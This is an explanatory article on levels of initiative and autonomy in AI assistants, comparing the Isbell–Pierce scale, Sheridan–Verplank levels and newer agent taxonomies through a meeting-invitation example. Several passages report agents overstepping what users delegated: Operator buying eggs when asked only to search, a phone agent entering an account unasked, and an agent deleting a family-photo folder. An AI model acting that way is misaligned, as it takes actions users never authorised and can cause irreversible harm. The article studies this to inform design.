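# How much initiative an AI assistant should take, from manual control to automated decisions

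## What it means for an assistant to take initiative

A software assistant helps a person with everyday work such as mail, scheduling, shopping or programming. Some assistants act only on request, while others speak up unprompted, propose things or finish a job by themselves. Designers have to choose how much initiative an assistant takes. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, have long studied this choice. In 2005, Charles Isbell and Jeffrey Pierce arranged the possibilities on a five-point scale, from the user doing everything to the system making the decisions.

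Suppose Ruth emails her colleague Martin to ask if they could meet on Thursday at three to go over the budget. Martin's assistant can read his email and calendar, and it might respond in one of four ways.

- It does nothing. Martin reads the email, opens his calendar and types in the meeting.
- It mentions the proposal: "Ruth suggests Thursday at 3. You are free." Such a message is a *notification*. It points something out, or says that help is available, and Martin can ignore it.
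- It drafts a calendar entry and waits. The draft is a *suggestion*, a proposed action that takes effect only if Martin accepts it.
- It books the meeting and tells Ruth yes. This is an *intervention*: the assistant acts in Martin's place without asking first.

Software for this job existed in the 1990s. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked with Outlook's mail and calendar. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely it was that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it waited, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the appointment. If it could not work out a day and time, it showed the most likely week instead. Even when it filled in the appointment, it left the user to correct and save the entry.

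### The basic terms

*Initiative* means starting or deciding something without being asked to at that moment. If Martin says "put Ruth's meeting in my calendar" and the assistant does so, the initiative was Martin's, however much work the assistant did. The assistant takes the initiative if it adds the meeting from Ruth's email before Martin has opened the email. *Proactivity* is acting on one's own initiative in anticipation of a need. Its opposite, *reactivity*, is waiting for a request.

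An assistant can also take initiative partway through a task that the user requested. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, to find cheap eggs nearby. Operator bought a dozen for about $31 on the journalist's card, though the journalist had only asked it to search. Martin would have the same complaint if he asked "am I free on Thursday?" and the assistant accepted the meeting.

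*Autonomy* is how far a system can choose and carry out actions without a person's input. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats it as a design decision separate from the system's capability. For example, designers can have a very capable agent stop at regular intervals for feedback, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple, narrow task.

Autonomy, or how far an assistant proceeds on its own, is easy to confuse with proactivity, which is acting without being asked. Suppose Martin asks the assistant to find an hour that suits five people. If it writes to all five, handles their replies, moves a clashing appointment and books a room, it is acting with considerable autonomy, but on an explicit request. An assistant that only points out, unasked, that Thursday's meeting clashes with Martin's train is proactive but has almost no autonomy. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026)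 similarly distinguishes what starts the work from how far the agent then proceeds. The trigger may be a user's request, an outside event such as the arrival of Ruth's email, or the agent's own review, such as a nightly check of the inbox that finds a proposal Martin never answered.

*Automation* means handing a person's work to a machine, and it requires no initiative. Martin could write a rule that copies every invitation from Ruth into his calendar as tentative. The rule runs without him, but he chose both the trigger and the action in advance. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao et al., 2026) calls this preset automation and gives the example of a timer, which starts the interaction but makes no proactive decision.

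*Direct manipulation* is at the other end. In this kind of interface, the user controls and performs every step by acting on visible objects, and sees each result at once. Martin drags the mouse from three to four on Thursday and a block appears. Horvitz listed the steps for scheduling from an email in Outlook without LookOut: find the button or menu item for the calendar, search for the day, enter the times, and fill in the subject.

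An *agent* is software that pursues a task over several steps on a user's behalf. The assistant that negotiates with five people is an agent, but a program that only displays a line about Ruth's email hardly qualifies. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no standard definition and compared those of two leading companies. OpenAI stresses that agents "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own process and tool use. Neither definition requires an agent to start anything, and many agents are entirely reactive.

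*Mixed initiative* means that the user and the system can each start, direct or hand over parts of a task. For example, the assistant drafts a calendar entry for Thursday, Martin moves it to Friday, and the assistant updates the reply to Ruth to match. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) places the idea between autonomous interface agents and direct user control. This fits its history, since Horvitz proposed it while HCI researchers were arguing over which of the two deserved their effort.

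### Why a reminder is hardly proactive

Organisational psychologists, who study behaviour at work, define proactivity more strictly than most software companies do. *Making things happen* (Parker, Bindl and Strauss, 2010) describes it as self-initiated effort to change one's work, or oneself, to bring about a different future. *Wise proactivity* (Parker and Liao, 2016) breaks this into three features. First, proactive behaviour looks ahead, so merely reacting to a crisis does not count, but fixing the cause so that the crisis cannot recur does. Second, it changes something, so an employee who foresees a need for new skills but does nothing about it has not been proactive. Third, it is self-started, so taking a course because the boss said to does not count.

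A plain reminder involves little initiative. At 2.45 on Thursday, Martin's phone shows "Budget meeting with Ruth, 3.00" because he set the alert on Monday. The message concerns the future, but Martin did the planning, and the alert makes a difference only if he had forgotten. An assistant takes more initiative if it finds on Wednesday that his train gets in at 3.20 and drafts a note to Ruth proposing four o'clock. Nobody asked for the note, the problem has not happened yet, and the meeting moves if Martin sends it.

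The psychologists' definition does not transfer to software whole. Parker and Liao say that proactivity comes from within, from a belief that something is important or interesting, and it is hard to know what that would mean for a calendar program. Tang and colleagues offer a definition that asks about choices and leaves motives out. For them an action is a proactive intervention if it meets four conditions:

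- The system itself introduces something that its instructions do not entail, such as an opportunity to help, a moment to act, a new subgoal, a question or a commitment to the outside world.
- It could have stayed silent, or done something else.
- It picks the action on the basis of beliefs about the user's aims, the situation and the consequences.
- It aims at a benefit that the user would endorse or that serves a shared task.

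Their term "intervention" can cover a question or a draft, as well as an action taken without asking. The timer does not meet the definition, because the user's rule fully determines when it goes off. Choosing the wording of a reply that Martin requested doesn't count either. But if an assistant receives a vague request, considers whether to act on its best guess or check first, and decides to check, it has made a proactive decision in this sense.

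Everyday usage is far looser. Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, a proposal for a research workshop, complain that the word "proactive" covers systems with very little in common. It is applied to reminders and recommendation services, and also to systems that anticipate a user's goal and act on it. Robotics has the same problem. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, found researchers using "proactivity" and "anticipation" for timing a movement precisely, opening a conversation, volunteering information, asking questions and doing chores ahead of need. Some researchers make robots proactive without using the term.

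Published definitions of proactivity disagree, partly about whether it includes autonomy. *Insights for Proactive Agents* (Viswanath and Buschmeier, 2025) quotes a definition from earlier work on dialogue systems that begins "an autonomous, anticipatory system-initiated behavior", which makes autonomy part of proactivity. *The New Social Image* (2026), a paper on AI in the workplace, reports a division of systems into reactive, proactive and autonomous, with autonomy as a separate class. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) finds that "proactivity" is used both for predicting what someone will need and for pursuing a goal through a long series of actions. These differences make it hard to combine results from different studies. People who welcome a proactive assistant that sends reminders, for example, may not welcome one that accepts invitations for them.

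Zargham and colleagues describe a related weakness in how proactive systems are measured. Researchers often use the System Usability Scale and the User Experience Questionnaire, two standard forms that users fill in after trying a product, but both have been validated only for reactive systems. Neither measures whether the system chose a good moment, whether its action matched the user's goal, or whether the user felt in control of something nobody had requested. The proposal is a call for research and reports no experiment in which either form gave a misleading score, but the worry is plausible. Martin might find his assistant simple and pleasant to use and still be furious that it said yes to Ruth. *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (2026) presents similar conclusions from another workshop. Participants held that the quality of the final output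 is not enough to judge such an agent by, and asked for methods that test whether taking the initiative was appropriate.

### Too little initiative and too much

If an assistant never starts anything itself, its user has to notice each task and ask for it. Patel and Chernova cite research showing that giving a robot its tasks can itself be a burden, and studies of domestic work in which the ideal helper sees what needs doing and does it. If Ruth's email sinks down the inbox on a busy day, a purely reactive assistant is no help, because the user has forgotten the email and won't ask about it.

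An assistant that takes too much initiative makes decisions that belong to someone else, and it will get some of them wrong. Martin may have intended to put Ruth off until the figures were ready. People also make this mistake with each other. Parker and Liao describe a lawyer, keen on promotion, who takes over her junior colleagues' work when it disappoints her. She ends up overwhelmed, and they resent her leadership.

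*KnowU-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that operate a phone, names both errors. "False passivity" is failing to step in when the user's habits warranted it. "Unwarranted intervention" is acting on a need the agent has made up. For example, one agent invented a wish to go shopping, opened a shopping app and went into the user's account page without asking permission. A text reading "Hi, this is Bob, my new number" is a harder case. It seems to invite an update to the contacts list, but the simulated user who received it had no habit of letting the phone do that. Ruth's email likewise makes a calendar entry plausible without giving anyone permission to create one.

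Patel and Chernova weigh a robot's benefits and harms together by comparing what happens with the robot to what would have happened without it. The robot helps if it saves effort on something the person would have done anyway, does something that would otherwise have gone undone, or frees time for other things. A wrong action counts against it whenever the person has to undo or redo the work. When they tested earlier methods with a simulated person who adapted to the robot, some of those methods added more work than they saved.

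How much harm a mistake does depends largely on whether anyone can reverse it. Martin can delete a calendar entry with one click, but he cannot unsend a message to Ruth. Wang and colleagues studied 695 publicly documented incidents involving AI agents and found 261 in which the agent went beyond what its user understood they had delegated. In 170 of those, the user was taking part at each step, so close involvement does not always prevent overreach. These are only the incidents people reported, so the figures don't measure how often such failures happen in use. With more autonomy, the damage could spread further before anyone saw it. One user asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, to tidy a computer desktop, could not see which files it was removing, and lost a folder of some 15 years of family photographs.

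Users who cannot predict how far an agent will go may also use it less freely. Lassiter and Bent cite a finding by Shome and colleagues that people hesitated to give an agent an instruction because they did not know how much it would do in response. Shome and colleagues called this "prompt gambling." Products often make this worse by offering only the extremes. According to Wang and colleagues, practitioners frequently have to choose between letting an agent finish a task on its own and approving every step, and users need controls in between.

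### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

People now delegate much larger tasks than adding a calendar entry. Axios reported in *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) that 80.6% of sampled individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than half an hour, and 25.6% had delegated something that would take a person over eight hours. A model estimated those durations, and the sample included only users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their queries. Use has also grown outside programming. By June 2026, median use of Codex in OpenAI's own legal department was 13 times what it had been the previous November.

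An agent that works for hours on one request makes many decisions that nobody asked it to make, and at each one it can carry on, ask or stop. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. Fortune (2026) reported that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks on which OpenAI's agents spent four to eight hours.

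Some agents start work without waiting for a request. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) is a developer guide to agents that stay idle most of the time and start when a timer fires or an event reaches their inbox. It attributes the recent revival of these agents partly to models that are better at judging when to check in with the user. An agent of this kind connected to Martin's mail can start work when Ruth's message arrives, before he has read it.

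## The Isbell and Pierce scale

Isbell and Pierce presented their scale in "An IP Continuum for Adaptive Interface Design", a paper for the 2005 HCI International conference. "IP" stands for interface proactivity, and an adaptive interface is one that adjusts to its user. Isbell was then an assistant professor at Georgia Tech, working on machine learning for autonomous agents. Isbell's *Publications* also lists two 2004 papers written with Pierce and others, one on predicting which task a person wants from their appliances and one on an alarm clock that supports routine decisions. Researchers still refer to the scale, as *Foundations of Proactive Agents* does in 2026.

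Kraus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Trust in Proactive Conversational Assistants*, restate the scale, and the description below follows theirs. It has five points:

1. The user does the task alone.
2. The system gives an alert, which tells the user to pay attention.
3. The system gives a notification, which tells the user exactly what to pay attention to.
4. The system makes suggestions, offering the user several options.
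5. The system makes the decision and acts for the user.

Martin's assistant had four possible responses to Ruth's email, and they match every point on the scale except the alert. Kraus and colleagues also use four actions in their experiments and leave out the alert. So far, "notification" has included alerts, but on this scale an alert and a notification give different amounts of information.

### Ruth's email at each point

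At the first point, the assistant does nothing with Ruth's email and needs no information about it. Martin does all the work, and any errors are his own. He may put the meeting on Tuesday, or forget the email until Ruth asks why he never replied.

An alert, such as a red mark on the mail icon, requires the assistant to know a little. It has to separate emails that need prompt action from those that can wait, but it does not have to work out what Ruth is asking for. Martin still has to find the email and do everything that follows. A false alarm makes him check the inbox and perhaps lose his train of thought. One false alarm does little harm, but Kraus and colleagues point to fire detectors, which people may stop using if false alarms are too common, even though this can be dangerous. If the mark fails to appear when it should, Martin is no worse off than without an assistant, unless he has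 stopped checking the inbox himself.

At the third point, the message gives the proposed time and whether Martin is free. The assistant has to extract the day and hour, work out which Thursday Ruth means, and compare it with the calendar. Martin no longer has to look anything up, but he still decides whether to go, makes the entry and writes the reply. A mistake here can do more harm than a false alarm because Martin may act on it. If Ruth meant Thursday of next week, when Martin is away, the assistant might check the wrong Thursday and tell him he is free. He might then accept without opening her email, where he could have caught the error.

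With suggestions, the assistant lists replies Martin could send: accept Thursday at three, propose Friday at ten, or put Ruth off until next week. Besides knowing when he is free, it now needs some idea of how long a budget meeting takes, how he likes to arrange his week and whether Ruth can wait. Martin picks one reply or ignores them all. He can reject a poor option in a few seconds, but a missing one may do more harm. Asking Ruth to send the figures would have made the meeting unnecessary, but Martin may never think of it with three ready-made replies in front of him.

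At the last point on the scale, the assistant accepts the invitation and books the hour. It has to predict what Martin would have chosen, which may depend on things that aren't in his mail or calendar, such as a wish to wait until the figures are ready. Martin has nothing to do if the assistant gets it right, but if it doesn't, he has to find out, cancel, and explain himself to Ruth, who may have rearranged her Thursday in the meantime.

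The points on the scale are in order, but the steps between them are not equal. Each step up to the fourth point gives Martin more information or more finished work, and he still makes every decision. At the fifth, the assistant decides for him, so a wrong decision takes effect without him, whereas a wrong alert, notification or suggestion can waste his time or mislead him.

The scale is a continuum, so designs can fall between the points. If the notification about Thursday had an "Accept" button, it would be close to a suggestion. One assistant can also work at several points, which *Improving Proactive Dialog Agents Using Socially-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes as typical of personal assistants. One of its examples is CALO, a research system that helped office workers manage their tasks. CALO weighed the benefits of stepping in against the drawbacks and adjusted its level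 of proactivity to match. The scale is therefore more useful for classifying single actions than whole products. Martin's assistant, for example, might file newsletters without asking but only notify him about invitations.

### The ten levels behind the scale

Isbell and Pierce adapted their scale from one engineers had devised for underwater machines. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles to search for, recover and handle objects. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and moving parts at the work site and a human operator somewhere else. Divers were nearing the greatest depths at which they could work, and nobody could yet build a robot to do one-off jobs there unaided. The practical option was to have a computer do part of the operator's work, so engineers had to decide which part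 to hand over.

Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* recalls that the popular view at the time was that a system was either automated or not. Sheridan and Verplank proposed their ten levels to counter this view. In 1951, Fitts had published a list of what people do better, such as improvising and exercising judgement, and what machines do better, such as responding quickly and applying great force smoothly. Such a list helps to assign a whole function to a person or a machine, while the ten levels describe how a person and a computer can divide up a single decision.

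The table paraphrases the levels from a later version, in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The third column applies each level to Ruth's email, and the last column gives the nearest of the five points.

| Level | What the computer does | With Ruth's email | Nearest point on the IP continuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no assistance | Martin does everything | 1, user alone |
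| 2 | Offers a full set of alternatives | Lists every hour when Martin is free | 4, suggestions |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | Lists three free hours | 4, suggestions |
| 4 | Recommends one alternative | Recommends Thursday at three | 4, suggestions |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the human approves | Accepts Thursday at three if Martin clicks "Yes" | 4, suggestions |
| 6 | Allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts | Accepts in half an hour unless Martin stops it | None |
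| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Accepts and tells Martin | 5, system decides |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | Accepts and tells Martin if he asks | 5, system decides |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | Accepts and tells Martin if it rates the meeting important | 5, system decides |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human | Runs Martin's calendar without him | 5, system decides |

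Other versions word the first level differently. In the version on Designing Buildings, a reference site for the construction industry, the operator does the task and then turns it over to the computer to implement. In the version on PetroWiki, a petroleum engineers' reference site, the human does the whole task "except for actual operation by machine". This wording suits undersea work, where a machine has to do the physical job no matter who makes the decisions. Read this way, the lowest level means that the human chooses the action, though a machine may still carry it out.

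### What changes between ten levels and five

Alerts and notifications have no counterpart among the ten levels. The computer gives no help at level 1 and already offers options at level 2, though in PetroWiki's version of level 2 the human has to ask for them. The two scales probably differ because they describe different kinds of work. An operator steering an underwater arm is already paying attention to the job, but Martin is busy with something else when Ruth writes, so an office assistant first has to get him to notice her email.

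The additions also shift the scale from autonomy towards initiative. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) reproduces O'Neil and colleagues' grouping of the ten levels, in which levels 1 to 4 have no autonomy, levels 5 and 6 have partial autonomy, and levels 7 to 10 have high autonomy. Under this grouping, an assistant that only sends alerts has no autonomy, even if it interrupts Martin forty times a day. Compared with the ten levels, the IP continuum distinguishes more finely among assistants that leave the decision to the user and less finely among those that act.

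Some useful distinctions disappear as a result. Levels 2 to 5 all fit under suggestions, although it makes a difference to Martin whether he sees every free hour or only one. The full list takes longer to read, but with a single recommendation he has to trust that the assistant has not passed over a better hour. The category also covers both level 4, where he still has to write to Ruth himself once he agrees, and level 5, where the assistant does it.

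The veto at level 6 has no place among the five points, so a designer using only those points would have to call it a suggestion or a decision, and either name would mislead. Suppose the assistant announces at noon that it will accept Ruth's invitation at half past twelve unless Martin objects. This goes further than a suggestion, because the assistant will act without his approval. But he can still prevent the action, which he cannot do if the assistant simply accepts. Approval and veto work in the same way as long as Martin answers. If he is on a train without a signal, a suggestion lapses and Ruth gets no reply, but under the veto arrangement she gets a yes. His control under a veto therefore depends on how long he has to object and whether he is likely to see the message in time.

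The scale merges levels 7 to 10 into its last point, so it no longer records whether the user hears about an action afterwards. That can determine how much harm an error does. If the assistant accepts the invitation on Monday although Martin wanted to wait, at level 7 he learns of it that day and can write to Ruth within minutes. At level 8 he has to ask, which he is unlikely to do unless he suspects something. At level 9 the same software decides whether to tell him, and if it wrongly treated the meeting as routine, it will probably treat the acceptance as routine too. At level 10 Martin may not find out until Ruth arrives on Thursday at three.

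Designers may not need all ten levels. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), which covers software for analysing data through charts, found only five of them in use. The highest was acting and then informing the user, as in Voyager, a program that works out the full specification of a chart and presents the result. This gives some support to a shorter scale, at least for that field. But Voyager's user sees the chart as soon as it is made, so the program hardly needs to report it separately. Email software can accept an invitation without Martin seeing the message, so the choice between levels 7 and 8 matters for software of that kind.

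Peng and colleagues shortened the list further, to three levels, for a robot that Kraus and colleagues describe. At the lowest level, the robot reacts to requests. At the middle level, it makes an assumption about what the user needs and lets the user verify it. At the highest, it acts on the assumption directly. Sheridan accepts in his book that a taxonomy of levels can take many forms. The number of levels depends on which differences a designer cares about, and someone building software that sends messages or spends money would do well to restore the veto and the report.

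### Effort saved and control given up

Kraus and colleagues take the scale's trade-off from Isbell and Pierce. As a system becomes more proactive, it takes more control and responsibility away from the user. The risk of failure also rises, because the system is more likely to act against the user's goal without asking for confirmation, which damages its relationship with the user.

The benefit of more initiative is less effort for Martin. An alert saves him from checking the inbox, and a notification saves him from searching the email and the calendar for the details. Suggestions save him from thinking up replies. If the assistant decides, he doesn't have to think about Ruth's email at all.

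Martin starts to give up control well before the last point on the scale. An assistant that sends alerts influences which emails he looks at first, and one that makes suggestions influences which replies he considers. He can overrule it in both cases, but only if he realises there was another email to read or another reply to send. Responsibility is harder to hand over. If the assistant accepts a meeting he cannot attend, Ruth will expect him to apologise, even though the assistant made the choice.

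The risk grows for two reasons. The assistant has to infer more at each step, from whether an email matters to what Martin would want, and each inference can be wrong. Martin also has fewer chances to catch a mistake. If the assistant confuses two Thursdays in a notification, he may spot it when he opens the calendar to make the entry. If it confuses them while accepting on his behalf, nobody checks the date before Ruth receives the answer.

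A step up the scale does not always save effort, since reading six options can take longer than writing a two-line reply. The lower points can also fail badly. Kraus and colleagues mention Clippit, Microsoft's Office Assistant, as a warning that badly judged proactivity drives users away. It interrupted people at inappropriate moments with useless help, which an assistant can do without making any decisions for the user. *Having Lunch Now* (2025) studies an agent that checks in with people each morning about their plans and each evening about how the day went. It cites earlier research in which highly proactive designs seemed intrusive, disruptive or controlling to people. It also notes that proactivity can keep a conversation on its goal but leave less room to adapt when the user's circumstances change. For example, a prompt about the plan Martin made at breakfast may not help him if his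 morning has gone wrong.

In 2021 Kraus and colleagues used the trade-off to explain why most applications went no further than notifications, as on desktops and smartphones, or suggestions, as on interactive television. The balance of drawbacks and benefits was easier to control at those levels. That description is now out of date, since people give agents work that lasts for hours and involves many decisions. The reasoning still applies to those agents, whose mistakes can do more harm than a bad television suggestion.

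### What the scale does not recommend

The five points run from less initiative to more, but this order doesn't imply that an assistant that decides is better than one that only notifies. Any of the five may be best for a given task. For an invitation from a stranger, it might be a notification, and for a weekly meeting that Martin has accepted fifty times, it might be a decision.

The ten levels were misunderstood in a similar way. Critics complained that they gave no guidance on how to use them in designing a system, but according to Sheridan's book, the original paper "never intended" to provide any. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* explicitly sets the same limit on its five levels, which it defines by the user's role. It describes how an agent at each level would handle the same request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's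 release. It presents these examples as descriptions, not as the best way to build an agent.

Parasuraman and colleagues did want to guide design, and presented their model as an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. They argued that this choice matters because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can require new coordination from the operator. For example, once an assistant answers Martin's invitations, he has to tell it about plans he used to keep in his head.

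The trade-off is the closest the IP continuum comes to advice, but it only identifies what a designer has to weigh. To choose a point on the continuum, the designer also needs to know how often the assistant is right, how serious its errors are and what its users prefer. Zargham and colleagues cite evidence that users typically want to keep control and favour low proactivity at first, which can rise with familiarity. The scale would describe assistants equally well if users preferred the opposite.

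Kraus and colleagues take their recommendations from a separate set of guidelines by Yorke-Smith. Under these guidelines, a proactive assistant should advance the user's interests, act within its knowledge and abilities, leave the user in control, make its actions understandable, avoid interfering with the user's own activities, and keep the risk of bad outcomes low. An assistant can break them at any point on the scale. A red mark that flashes all afternoon interferes with Martin's work. An assistant that files a newsletter by itself, tells him and lets him move it back may satisfy all of them.

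That last case is a problem for any scale with a single line from user control to automation. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* reports Shneiderman's objection that such a line assumes more automation must mean less human involvement. Shneiderman considers this assumption oversimplified and potentially dangerous, and rates automation and human control separately. The IP continuum puts the assistant that files newsletters and lets Martin undo the filing at the same point as one that deletes them without telling him.

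## How to classify a design

One product can work at several points on the scale, so it is best to classify one function in one situation at a time. For example, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, and applies them to the feature in use rather than to the car. One car may have cruise control at Level 1, a motorway assistant at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4, and be at Level 0 when all of them are off.

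Six questions place a function:

1. Who starts it?
2. Who finds the options?
3. Who chooses among them?
4. Who carries out the choice?
5. Does the user learn what happened?
6. Can the user undo it?

The first four follow a survey from the early 1990s, in which Dieterich and colleagues sorted more than 200 papers on interfaces that adapt to their users. They split each adaptation into initiative, proposal, decision and execution. In *Towards an Extended Model of User Interface Adaptation*, López-Jaquero, Vanderdonckt and colleagues object that this list ends once the system has made the change. They argue that an adapting interface always confuses people to some extent, and that people are likely to reject it if nothing helps them follow what happened. In *A Profile and Design Space for Characterizing User Interface Adaptation*, López-Jaquero, Motti and colleagues (2021) distinguish systems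 that propose a change and wait for the user's decision from systems that make the change and then let the user reject it. Asking first is more cautious but can become cumbersome.

It can be hard to tell who takes the initiative. Martin may have switched on his spam filter years ago, but the filter still takes the initiative because it classifies each new message. If he wrote a rule to block one address, that would be preset automation, and the initiative would be his.

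When the user has asked for help, it can also be unclear who chooses. In their earlier paper, López-Jaquero and colleagues call it *delegation* if the helper returns the results and whoever asked can still make the final choice. They call it *transfer* if the helper decides and at most sends a notification. Martin delegates if he asks for a list of free hours and picks one. He transfers the choice if he says "find a time with Ruth" and the assistant books Thursday.

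The answers about options and choice determine a function's point on the IP continuum. If the system chooses, the function belongs at the last point. If the system finds options and the user chooses, it belongs at suggestions. If the system offers no options, it may still give a notification or an alert. If it gives neither, the user is working alone. The remaining answers don't change the function's number, so they are worth recording beside it.

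### Five products on the scale

The table applies the questions to typical versions of five products. Each row covers a single function.

| Function | Who starts? | Who finds options? | Who chooses? | Who carries it out? | Is the user told? | Can the user undo it? | Nearest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spelling checker underlines a doubtful word | Checker | Nobody, until Martin clicks the word | Martin | Martin | Yes, by the underline | Yes | 3, notification |
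| An email program shows three short replies to Ruth | Program | Program | Martin | Program, when he clicks | Yes | Only until the reply goes out | 4, suggestions |
| A spam filter moves a message to the junk folder | Filter | Filter | Filter | Filter | Only if he looks in the folder | Yes, until the folder empties itself | 5, system decides |
| Satellite navigation proposes a route to an address | Martin | Satnav | Martin | Martin, by driving | Yes | Yes, though he may lose time | 4, suggestions |
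| A coding agent fixes a bug that Martin has described | Martin | Agent | Agent | Agent | Usually, in a summary | File changes, yes; deleted data or sent messages, often not | 5, system decides |

A small change to a product can move it to another row. *Automation*, a chapter of an HCI textbook (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025), uses the spelling checker as an example of dividing a task into parts. The software finds and highlights the error, and the user has to correct it. A phone keyboard that replaces the word as Martin types may use the same dictionary, but it chooses the correction itself, so it belongs at the last point. The satnav's classification also changes if it detects a traffic jam halfway through the journey, because it now starts the function itself. It may offer the new route or simply switch to it.

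### Starting is different from deciding

The spam filter and the coding agent are both at the last point, but they take very different kinds of initiative. The filter acts on messages that Martin has never seen. The agent waits for his request, then may make hundreds of choices without consulting him. If he tells it that the totals in a budgeting program show the wrong currency, it might read the code, conclude that an outdated library is the cause, install a newer version, edit eleven files to work with it, write a test and report that the totals are right.

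The spelling checker does the reverse. It may start dozens of times on a page, and it decides nothing about the text.

The IP continuum uses one scale for both whether the system starts an interaction and whether it makes the decision, so it cannot show the difference between them. At the middle points, the system speaks up without being asked, and at the last point it also decides. This suits an assistant that watches an inbox, but the scale has no separate place for software that waits for a request and then makes the decision itself.

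Designers need to know whether a user objects to the assistant starting tasks unasked or to the choices it makes during a task, because the remedies differ. If Martin complains that his assistant does things he never asked for, its designers can restrict what triggers it. If he complains that the coding agent picked the wrong library, a stricter trigger won't help, since he did ask for the repair. The agent needs to consult him at some point during the work.

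The classification also depends on the size of the function. Martin started the bug fix, but the agent started the library upgrade, which he had not mentioned and which could break another program. It therefore makes sense to classify the whole request first, then separately classify any step that spends money, deletes something, contacts other people or changes things outside the task. A coding agent might install a new library by itself but ask before it touches the live database, and a single label for "fixing bugs" would hide this difference.

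### Rating four stages of the work

Parasuraman and colleagues offered one way to break up the single number in 2000. They began with a simple model of how a human operator handles information: sensing it, perceiving it and holding it in working memory, deciding, and selecting a response. For each stage there is a corresponding kind of work that a machine can take over, and designers can rate how far it does so. Hornbæk and colleagues illustrate the four kinds:

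- *Gathering information*. At a low level, a system moves a radar sensor to keep it on a target. At a moderate level, it sorts incoming data by priority or highlights some of it.
- *Analysing information*. At a low level, a system extends a trend, for example to predict an industrial plant's output. At a higher level it combines several sources, as when a display draws a landing strip over a pilot's view.
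- *Deciding*. The system selects among alternatives, for example by replanning a flight to avoid bad weather.
- *Acting*. The system carries out the choice. A photocopier does this when it sorts, collates and staples.

Analysis and decision are easy to confuse because both can end in a message on a screen. The difference, according to Hornbæk and colleagues, is that a decision requires an assumption, stated or hidden, about what the possible outcomes are worth. An assistant can work out that Martin is free on Thursday without information about what he values, but recommending Thursday over Friday requires an assumption about the worth of a quiet Friday.

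The ten levels then provide a scale for grading the deciding stage. Hornbæk and colleagues give the example of a plane flying towards the ground. A system that recommends a manoeuvre, which the pilot can ignore, may be at level 4. A system that takes control if the pilot doesn't act is somewhere between levels 5 and 8, depending on how long it gives the pilot to respond and what it reports.

The result is a profile of four ratings. A notification about Ruth's email rates high on gathering and analysis, because the assistant has read the message and checked the calendar, and zero on deciding and acting. Alerts and notifications automate the early stages and leave the later ones to the user, so a profile can describe them even though they have no place among the ten levels. A satnav has a similar profile, except that it also recommends a route.

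The coding agent's profile helps show where Martin has control. Many such agents can ask permission before running a command, which lowers the rating for acting but may barely change the rating for deciding. Martin could approve every command without considering whether upgrading the library was a good idea. If he wants a say in that decision, the agent has to show him its diagnosis and two or three possible repairs before it begins.

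Hornbæk and colleagues explain how designers can use the ratings to choose how much to automate. The designer picks a provisional level for each kind of work and considers whether it will raise people's mental workload, leave them less aware of what is going on, make them complacent or let their skills decay. The designer then considers how reliable the system is and how serious a bad outcome would be, and revises the levels if necessary.

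The stages describe software more reliably than they predict what its users will do. Replying to comments by the human-factors researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, in which case the models' predictions fail to match what researchers observe in real work. A profile can therefore show that a coding agent leaves the final decision to Martin, but not how carefully he will make it.

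The four stages also do not show who started the work. The spam filter and the coding agent both gather and analyse information, decide and act, so both rate high at every stage, even though only the coding agent waits for a request.

### Classifying by the user's role

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang name each level after the user's role. The table gives their five roles, the controls they consider essential for each, and an example based on public releases and demonstrations up to June 2025. Products have changed since then.

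| Level and role | What the user does | Essential controls | Example from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for parts of it | The user keeps the plan; the agent acts only on request or after approval | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2, collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can edit or take over its work | Handover in both directions; a shared view of progress | OpenAI's Operator |
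| 3, consultant | Supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | GitHub Copilot Agent |
| 4, approver | Responds when the agent is stuck, needs a password or plans something consequential | Approval for consequential actions; conditions the user can set | Devin |
| 5, observer | Watches the agent's activity logs | An emergency off switch | The AI Scientist |

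Neighbouring roles can look alike. Feng and colleagues distinguish them using their example of a report on the economic impact of generative AI. A collaborator edits the agent's plan directly and does some of the work themselves, such as analysing the data, whereas a consultant asks for changes and the agent rewrites the plan. The consultant can pause the agent but may be unable to take over.

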